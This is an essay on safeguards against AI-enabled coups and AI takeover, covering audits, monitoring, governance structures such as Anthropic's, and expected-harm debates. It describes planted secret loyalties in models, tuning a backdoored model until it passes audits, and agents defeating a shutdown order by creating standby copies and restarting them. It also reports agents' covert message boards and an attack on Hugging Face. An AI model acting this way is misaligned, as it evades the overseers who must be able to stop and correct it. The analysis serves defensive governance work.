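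Some protections can't be removed without another party's consent. A government that buys an AI system cannot rewrite the terms of service alone, and Forethought considers such contracts a particularly promising way to divide power, especially if either side can veto a dangerous project. This works only while the two sides want different things. A president and a chief executive who were plotting together could amend the contract, and a government could also switch to a supplier with looser terms. If one company were far ahead, the government might be the weaker party. Cotra describes a future in which the police and the military rely entirely on the leading company's AI, and a government in that position could hardly enforce a contract against its supplier. A contract also doesn't help if it leaves out the right limit. In his AXRP interview, Davidson says that current American law might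 allow military robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

Removing a safeguard can also attract attention. Forethought expects powerful people to resist if a leader takes away their information or their share in decisions. That is plausible for anything they receive on a schedule. A regulator who expects a report every 90 days will notice if one does not arrive. But if someone excluded one executive's account from the monitor, the number of alerts would barely change and nobody outside would know. People who notice a problem may also fail to stop it. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board in June and let the tests continue. An executive who ended an inspection could blame a leak, and the inspectors might need weeks to show that there had been none.

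A third reply is that it is harder to justify removing a safeguard that uses few resources. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models, so an executive could present cutting it as an ordinary way to save money. Nobody could say that about sending a 32-byte fingerprint to an outside body once a day. But a leader can always cite secrecy instead of cost, and needs an argument only while there are colleagues to persuade. Nathan Reeves, the fictional project head, had no colleagues left to persuade by the time he gave his order.

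Many would-be usurpers may be opportunists. Forethought thinks that denying them an easy opening might prevent most coup attempts, even if a determined leader could still get around the protections. Nobody has data on this, but it seems the most persuasive of the replies. Reeves is an example, since his AI adviser suggested the secret loyalty after he had become afraid of the Pentagon. If the adviser had refused to help, or the plan had needed three officials' consent, he might have dropped it. However, leaders also remove safeguards for innocent reasons, such as launching a product sooner, and this still leaves an opening that can be exploited later.

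Finally, leaders who do not know who will end up on top have a reason to support limits on everyone. If five companies have equal chances of winning the race, each chief executive has an 80% chance of living under someone else's AI. If one company's chance of winning rises to 80%, its chief executive has much less to gain from limits and more power to block them. Leaders therefore need to agree on limits while the race is close. The White House accord of September 2026 shows that rivals will endorse shared limits at that stage, but it created no legal duties, so they gave up little by signing it. Forethought notes that laws are harder to pass than company policies but also harder to remove.

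### Putting a safeguard beyond one person's reach

Outsiders can protect a company's records without being able to read them. In one kind of tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who edits an old entry changes its fingerprint and must then change every later entry to match. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to several outside bodies each day, an executive who wants to rewrite last March's training records has to persuade all of them to replace their copies. The executive could order staff to stop keeping the log, but the outside bodies would notice the next day when no fingerprint arrived. They could not reconstruct records the company had destroyed, so the most important ones also need an encrypted copy somewhere else.

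A company could deposit its models' weights in the same way. Audits in 2026 missed a hidden loyalty even in a small model, and a deposited copy would let investigators test the same model years later with better tools. Anyone planting a loyalty would then risk being caught by methods not yet invented. The copy would have to match the model in service, which a fingerprint can confirm.

The deposit would also attract thieves. One protection is to encrypt the file and split the key among several holders, so that a set number of them must cooperate to open it. If any three of five holders can rebuild the key, a thief who has the file needs help from three of them, and a plotter who wants to prevent a test needs three to refuse. An intermediate threshold is safer than requiring all five, which would let any one holder block the test, or only one, which would let any dishonest holder unlock the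 model. The encrypted file also has to be stored in more than one place, so that no single custodian can delete every copy.

Rival companies' models could audit each other. A loyalty planted in one company's model probably won't be in a competitor's, because the plotter would have needed access to both companies. To protect trade secrets, the rival's model could read the training data and question the suspect model inside a sealed environment that releases only the audit's findings. But the company under audit would be running that environment, so the rival would need proof that nobody had altered its model there. A competitor also has a commercial motive to report problems that do not exist, so a third party should be able to reproduce its findings. Cross-auditing would be least reliable if one company were so far ahead that its model could fool all the others, which is also when a coup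 by its leaders would be most feasible.

Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, which it calls "AI whistleblowing". The chief executive can dismiss the company's security team, so alerts should also go to an outside evaluator or a legislative committee. An executive might cut the connection, but the recipient could detect this by having a trusted employee make fake requests at random times and checking that the alerts arrive. It would be harder to detect an executive using a separate model that has no guardrails and sends no alerts. False alarms would put innocent people under suspicion, so recipients should investigate before they publish anything.

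Employees can insist on proof that the safeguards work. Cotra wants companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for the chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. She adds that a third party would have to verify this. Engineers could make such verification a condition of staying, and might ask an outside evaluator to confirm, for instance, that the monitor covers executives' accounts. Forethought wants employees to keep their influence over AI development, and separate human teams to control its different stages, even once AI could replace them. Employees would have to secure this early, because threatening to resign gives them little leverage once executives no longer need them.

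Forethought also recommends strong, independent boards. To restrain a chief executive, a board needs the power to dismiss them and information that does not pass through them first. It can protect the public only if the chief executive cannot choose its members. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the White House accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards.

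### The smallest group that could disable everything

One way to compare such arrangements is to list, for each safeguard, the people who could disable it without outsiders noticing, and then find the smallest group that could disable them all. Here is an invented company before and after it moves its safeguards out of the chief executive's reach:

| Safeguard | Who could quietly disable it before | Who could quietly disable it after |
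|---|---|---|
| Reports on what the models can do | Head of policy or chief executive | Director of the outside evaluator that writes them |
| Records of training | Head of security or chief executive | Head of the outside body that holds a copy |
| Monitoring of AI use | Head of safety or chief executive | Independent director who receives the alerts |

Before the change, the number is one because the chief executive is on every list, and it would stay at one even if the company added ten more safeguards under the same person. After the change, it is three if the three people are unconnected. It would fall to two if the evaluator and the record-keeper depended on the same donor, who could pressure both. It would rise to five if three separate bodies held copies of the records and a plotter had to corrupt all of them.

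The number does not measure how hard each person is to bribe, threaten or deceive. It also leaves out what a leader can do openly. For example, the chief executive could still stop sending records to the outside body, but the head of that body would know it had happened.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) presents a more formal version of this question for AI agents. In its model, the government has lawfully ordered a dangerous AI program to stop, and five agents run the computing infrastructure. From the starting position, no agent can restart the program alone, but two can do so together. The scheduling agent classifies the program as critical and creates a standby copy that the order does not cover, and the continuity agent, whose job is to keep services running, starts the copy. In another route, the planning agent designates the program as critical, the cyber-defence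 agent flags the official who gave the order, which voids it, and the continuity agent restarts the program. In total, 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can defeat the order.

Sahoo and Shenk derived these results by hand, without an experiment, and they do not model executives, but some of their points apply to companies. Someone who checked each agent's permissions separately, from the starting position, would find no way to restart the program. But once past changes have made the program critical and given it a standby copy, the continuity agent can restart it alone. Similarly, an executive who obtained one harmless-looking exception this year might need fewer accomplices next year. Restricting the continuity agent blocks both routes, because it takes part in each. Sahoo and Shenk do not count a backup outside the agents' system as independent if it relies on the same identity system.

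### Who controls Anthropic

*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, explained who would control the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

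No single founder controls that share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if a majority of the founders cannot agree, its votes follow those of the ordinary shares. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Until then, ordinary shareholders generally cannot change the outcome of a vote.

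If all seven founders take part, a founder who wanted to direct the share's votes would need three of the others. The trust has five seats, four of them filled in October. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them could replace most of the board. A founder who wanted to choose every director would therefore need six other people: three founders and three trustees. Requiring six people is a far better safeguard than requiring one. But the trustees' voting rules are uncertain because, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out, the trust's founding agreement is not public.

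Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The need for a vote reduces the risk, since a founder would have to win over thousands of employees, and that would be hard to do in secret. Employees also have a financial interest in the outcome. Herbst reports that about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion at the end of the first day's trading.

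Vacancies can matter more than the formal rules. loops describes the board as it was in early October, before the offering. It had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four, but one of those was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, who were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and a director elected by investors. The chief executive could break a tie, so until someone filled the empty seat, a chief executive in that position needed only two other directors to win a vote.

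KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent. A separate safety and risk committee consists of two outsiders, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

All this determines who can replace the directors, not who can switch off a monitor. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors, who supervise the managers, who direct the staff. If a manager quietly narrowed what the monitors covered, the trustees could respond only after the news had passed back up that chain. The smallest group able to defeat the daily controls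 might still be one executive and a cooperative engineer. Having the monitoring team or METR's inspectors report directly to the safety committee would help more than adding another trustee.

### Company chiefs or heads of government?

According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, some people who worry about deliberate power grabs are mostly thinking of the head of an AI company, and others of a head of state.

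The most detailed estimates come from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post of 26 November that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimates have wide ranges and reflect little more than one careful person's judgment, because they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

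Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. In one of the two likeliest routes, an authoritarian state gains the lead in AI over democratic countries. In the other, a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus puts the figure this low mainly because a company's own government could notice the growing threat and intervene.

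*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) gives a rough guess of 2% to 20%, from members of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, for the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator if there is no AI takeover. Davidson roughly estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. These estimates are for different events (an autocracy winning the race, for example, would not count as a coup in the United States), but none is small enough to ignore.

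If nonplus is about right, safeguards inside AI companies can deal with only part of the problem. Even if they eliminated the risk from company leaders acting alone, about 15 of the 23 percentage points would remain. The safeguards would also make it harder for a president and a company to plot together, since the company's staff could still notice the work. They would do nothing to stop an autocracy from taking the lead, and could make that more likely if they slowed down companies in democracies.

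The 8% also depends on disclosure. A government can stop a company from becoming too powerful only if it knows what the company's models can do. But reports on what the models can do could also help a president who wanted them for himself. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations restrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations. This is another reason to send copies of the reports to opposition legislators.

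The smallest-group test gives a different result when the plotter is a head of government. Three outside bodies may be independent of a company's chief executive, but if all three are in one country and its president can threaten them with prosecution, the smallest group may again be one person. Keeping some copies abroad would help. This is easy for fingerprints but much harder for weights, which no government would want held abroad.

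Forethought suggests that countries could also share decisions about AI, and cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use atomic bombs against third parties without the other's consent. Such an agreement gives a veto to a foreign government, which no president can dismiss, but it lasts only as long as the weaker country is able to insist on it, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

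## Where preventing coups and preventing AI takeover call for different measures

Most safeguards against a coup also help against an AI takeover. Tom Davidson said in his AXRP interview that the two aims clash mainly over whether to merge AI development into a single project. That is broadly right, but a company that designed its safeguards only for misaligned AI would leave its own leaders free to plot a coup. Two common safety precautions, restricting access to dangerous models and delaying their release, can also make a coup easier.

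### What each safeguard has to cover

To judge the risk of an AI takeover, outsiders mainly need to know what a system can do, whether it tends to disobey, and whether anyone would notice. To judge the risk of a coup, they also need to know who is using it. Imagine two companies with the same model and the same test results. At one, 3,000 employees share the model, while at the other, five executives use half the computing power for their own projects. Reports on the model's abilities would be identical, but a coup is much more likely at the second company. Forethought therefore says that no single team or small group of executives should have much stronger AI research abilities than everyone else, whether from a better model or more computing power.

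Reports of a misaligned model and reports of misuse by a company's leaders also need to go to different people. A chief executive who learns that a model is misaligned usually wants it fixed, so an internal report may be enough. An internal report on the chief executive's own use of the model would go to the person it is about.

Security against AI takeover can rely on executives, who don't want to lose control of their systems either, but security against coups has to restrict what executives can do. These needs conflict in an emergency. If an agent is copying itself to outside servers, one person should be able to stop it without waiting for a committee. But someone who can also restart it, retrain it or remove its monitors has most of what they would need to stage a coup. A company can meet both needs by letting any one of several people stop a system, while requiring several to agree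 before anyone starts or alters one.

Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgment. The switch would work on both misaligned robots and secretly loyal ones. But a general who controlled all the switches could turn off the units that opposed him and keep the rest running.

To guard against AI takeover, monitors look for "rogue deployments", in which a model runs without the company's permission. A company leader plotting a coup doesn't need one, because he can authorise the work himself. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that people worried about coups should pay more attention to these "legitimate" uses, and that monitoring all large uses of computing power would cover both threats. Forethought adds that AI research projects that use a lot of computing power could require approval from more people and closer review.

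A company that reviewed every project using at least 1% of its computing power would never have more than 100 to review at once, which is manageable. Such a rule should have drawn attention to the AI workforce of Nathan Reeves, the fictional project head. But it would miss small jobs, such as planting a few hundred poisoned documents.

### A planted loyalty and an accidental goal

A secretly loyal model and an accidentally misaligned one could look the same in tests. The main difference is that the loyal model has a human accomplice.

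A human accomplice makes a model's bad goal harder to find. Training that produces such a goal by accident isn't designed to get past the auditors, but an accomplice who knows how the audits work can keep adjusting the model until it passes. Davidson therefore wants companies to keep the code for these tests away from the people who shape a model's behaviour. The accomplice can also explain away a strange result, cut an inspection short, or use money and authority to get the model into places it could not reach alone. A chief executive who found an accidental goal would normally have no reason to protect it.

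On the other hand, a person who tampers with training has to use systems that the company controls, and may leave traces in its logs, data or code. Investigators can look for a culprit and use motive to narrow the list of suspects. The threat of prison can also deter people, but it has no effect on a training process. A model with a secret loyalty may also need some way to recognise the person it serves, so investigators can pose as that person and check whether its behaviour changes. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to deal with loyalties that a company states openly, but that hidden ones require technical defences of this kind.

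Some cases fall in between. A model could become loyal to its company's founder by accident, as may have happened when Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinions. If such accidents were common, an engineer who had planted a loyalty could claim that it arose by accident. Good training records would help investigators distinguish planted loyalties from accidental ones.

Fear of misalignment might deter some plotters. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, suggested that a company that had taught a model to deceive everyone else would wonder whether the model was deceiving the company too. Even a 5% chance of that might be enough to stop an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced. He argued that the company could keep some tests that it had never trained the model to pass. He also expects planted loyalties to become feasible before models can work out by themselves how to fool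 every test. And a company already willing to sell the model would have accepted most of the risk. But he agreed that a plotter would want to get the model into the army faster than its rivals, so a company that took misalignment seriously would have a reason to hesitate.

### How many people should be able to use a dangerous model

Each additional person who can use a dangerous model might misuse it or let a thief in. That is a good reason to restrict access, but if the restriction leaves only one person or a small group with access, it creates the advantage that a plotter needs. Forethought compares four arrangements by their risk of a coup and their risk of proliferation, meaning that terrorists or hostile states get hold of the ability. The trade-off looks roughly like this:

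| Who can use the dangerous ability | Risk of a coup | Risk of proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low, if nobody can get around the guardrails | Low |
| One person or small group | Very high | Low, unless someone steals the model |
| Several independent parties | Lower, because they can watch and counter one another | Somewhat higher, because there are more places to steal it from |
| Everyone | Lowest | Highest |

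Forethought strongly advises against giving only one actor access. Denying everyone access can lead to the same result, because if one insider can get around the guardrails, that insider becomes the only person with access.

For abilities such as weapons research, giving access to a handful of independent parties seems the best compromise. If each party has an independent 1% chance per year of letting the model leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% a year with five parties and 63% with 100. The benefit for preventing coups grows much more slowly than this risk, since one honest party with the same abilities may be enough to expose a plot. The parties could also use the model through a monitored connection instead of each holding a copy of the weights. If even that is too dangerous, Forethought wants several trusted outsiders to see the records of how others use the model. Forethought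 thinks developers can make most abilities public with negligible risk, so those abilities don't need these measures.

Tight restrictions have a mixed effect on the risk of AI takeover. They make it harder for someone to steal a misaligned model and run it elsewhere, but they also leave fewer researchers to study it and do nothing to stop it from causing harm inside the company.

### Delaying public release

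Delaying a model's release gives the company time to test it and fix any problems. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the delay also lets the people who run banks, power grids and armies use it to repair their systems before criminals get it.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from June 2026, argues that delaying a model's release may do more harm than good unless the company also slows down development and its own use of the model. Companies use each model to help build the next. The goals of a model capable enough to take over after its release will depend on the earlier model that did much of the research, so a safety check at release comes too late. The company might not be able to hold such a model back anyway, because the model could appear safe, rivals could force the company to release it, or it could escape.

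Meanwhile, the delay widens the gap between what insiders can use and what everyone else can use. The public has less time to understand what is coming, outside researchers have to study weaker models, and power becomes more concentrated. The post gives Claude Mythos as an example of unnecessary delay. Anthropic had been using the model internally for four months, and according to the post, it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

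The post accepts that delaying a model's release reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over the next one to five years is unclear, partly because society would be less prepared for a sudden jump in ability. Plausibly the biggest downside of release, according to the post, is that it speeds up AI research, since other companies can use the model as a researcher or train their own models on its answers. This leaves less time to make AI safe and shrinks the leading company's lead. A smaller lead helps prevent coups, but it may make AI takeover harder to prevent by making the race more reckless. The post also concedes that delaying public release might be a useful step towards slowing internal use.

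According to the post, laws such as California's SB 53 could widen the gap, because they require companies to publish safety reports before releasing a model. SB 53 does not require a report before a company uses a model internally.

The post favors releasing models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before companies use them for that research. Releasing the models that worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 would be hard to defend if those models are as difficult to control as Axios's sources said. But the same evidence is also a reason for the companies not to use them in their own research. If a company must hold a model back, it could let rival companies, government testers and legislators' advisers use it under supervision. According to the post, limited releases would probably miss most of the benefits of a public release. They would at least end the company's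 exclusive access, though.

### One national project or several

A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Rose Hadshar and Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

A single project would have no domestic competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could slow a race between several companies, and competition also gives companies a reason to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research.

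Merging American AI projects into one government project could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling computing power might lengthen it, giving the United States more time to pause when the technology became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government project might be slow and bureaucratic. If leaders had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they would also find it politically harder to pause.

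Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and would probably get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and might face stronger attacks before its defences were ready.

Critics of having several projects compare each project to a draw from an urn containing aligned and misaligned systems. If each project had an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned system that could take over, having four projects instead of one would raise the total risk from 5% to about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The real increase would be smaller, because companies use similar methods and their risks would overlap. If one system were misaligned, the other three might also be able to contain it, though the critics doubt that having an aligned system a few months earlier would help much. The critics also expect a single project to be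 more secure. One reply is that the US government could probably bring two to five projects up to level 4 on RAND's security scale, and perhaps level 5.

The case against a single AI project is mostly about coups. If the project planted a secret loyalty in its models, few outsiders would have the skill to find it, and the project's own audits might rely on AI systems with the same loyalty. The army and the government would have no other supplier, so the loyalty would reach every AI system they used. With two developers, one company's AI could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down.

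Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of having a single project very unclear, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They acknowledge they could be wrong in several ways, for example if only a single project could be made secure enough, or if the danger of AI takeover is much greater than they think. They also think how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed single project could even make a coup less likely than it was in 2025, when companies faced few constraints, but that several well-regulated projects would probably be safer still.

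A safer single project might do only the pre-training and safety testing, and let several companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought would add oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries. But a powerful project could abandon these rules, whereas competing companies have to offer customers good models to survive. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that countries share a project with a monopoly on AGI, partly to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. This could reduce the number of dangerous projects without putting one head of state in charge, but the leading country would have to give up some of its advantage.

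### Could preventing coups do net harm?

When Forethought published its report on coups, Davidson argued that the problem deserved more attention even if a takeover by people were only a tenth as bad as one by AI, because so few people were working on it. Critics replied that, on that assumption, preventing coups might make things worse. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Rule by a small group would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.
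2. A successful coup would end most of the competition that makes AI takeover likely, and so prevent one.
3. Without a coup, the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%.
4. A successful coup would therefore reduce the expected harm.

Suppose an AI takeover has a harm of 100, a coup 10, and neither 0. If the risk of AI takeover is 20%, the expected harm without a coup is 20, which is worse than the coup's 10. If the risk is 5%, the expected harm is 5, so the coup is worse. The two are equal at 10%, which is Davidson's rough estimate of the risk of AI takeover.

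Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the report, agreed that a successful coup would make AI takeover less likely, but he thought the argument compared the wrong cases. If AI systems were able to seize a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order, they were probably well aligned. AI takeover would then have been unlikely even without the coup, so the coup would mostly have replaced a good outcome. Suppose AI takeover counts as a harm of 100 and a coup as a harm of 10, and the risk of AI takeover is 20% overall but only 5% in worlds where the systems would obey a plotter. The coup then causes a harm of 10 to avoid an expected harm of 5, rather than 20.

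Finnveden added that a coup attempt gives misaligned AI an unusually good opportunity to take power. The plotter has to trust AI systems with enormous power and can't easily use people to supervise them, since most people would oppose the plot. If 30% of otherwise successful attempts ended with the AI keeping power, and AI takeover counts as a harm of 100 and a human coup as 10, the expected harm of an attempt would be 37 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10). Preventing it would then be worthwhile unless the risk of AI takeover was already above 37%.

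Another participant in the discussion questioned whether a coup would make AI takeover much less likely. They argued that the race with other countries would continue, that misaligned systems might keep a human ruler in place for as long as he was useful, and that a country that had failed to prevent a coup had probably neglected security and audits too. Finnveden replied that a country with AI this capable might be far enough ahead to end the international race, but accepted that this would not work if the race was close.

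Davidson rejects the first premise as well. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. He argues that developers reward models for kindness and honesty more consistently than evolution or society rewards people, and that a person willing to seize power may be unusually ruthless, vengeful or even sadistic. He also gives reasons for the opposite view: an AI takeover would mean that alignment had failed, the values of future AI are much more uncertain than those of people, and future training may reward productivity more than kindness. His case has since weakened, because many of the OpenAI agents involved in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face recognised that it was unethical. But if a coup would be even half as bad as an AI takeover, the critics' argument would work only if the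 risk of AI takeover exceeded 50%.

Davidson also argues that preventing coups usually makes AI takeover less likely. If winning the AI race could make someone a dictator, companies and governments have more reason to race recklessly. A misaligned system could gain influence by offering ambitious people power in exchange for help, a strategy he compares to the conquistadors' use of local rivalries. Plotters would also take risks such as teaching models to fool audits or following an AI's plans without understanding them.

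These are reasons to expect most measures to help against both threats, but a particular measure could still be an exception. On the critics' figures, a measure that made a coup one percentage point less likely would do net harm if it made an AI takeover more than 0.1 points more likely. Davidson and Finnveden both accept that such effects could matter and that people should judge each measure separately. Finnveden gives the example of a helpful effect in which a government demands alignment audits because it fears coups, and so also finds accidental misalignment. Davidson is less sure about disclosure. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might not want outsiders to interfere with it, but Davidson thinks no company deserves that trust. He guesses that a single project would make coups more likely and AI takeover less likely, although in an earlier note he and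 Hadshar doubted that it would reduce takeover risk by much.

Politics could also distort efforts to prevent coups. A leader who feared a rival's coup might put allies in charge of AI companies or speed up the AI race, and justify these actions as coup prevention.

| Measure | Likely effect on the risk of a coup | Likely effect on the risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lowers it if reports cover who uses the systems and reach people the leaders don't control | Probably lowers it, unless the reports speed up the race |
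| Insider security | Lowers it if the controls bind executives | Lowers it, but doesn't correct goals that arise by accident |
| Monitoring | Lowers it if it covers authorised work and alerts go to independent people | Lowers it if someone acts on the alerts in time |
| Restricting dangerous models to a few people | Raises it, most of all if only one person or group has access | Mixed: theft is harder, but fewer people can study the model |
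| Delaying public release while internal use continues | Raises it, unless independent outsiders get early access | Unclear: there is more time for testing, but the model may already be building its successor |
| Merging development into one national project | Probably raises it, though a very good design could avoid this | Disputed: there is less racing at home, but perhaps more with China |
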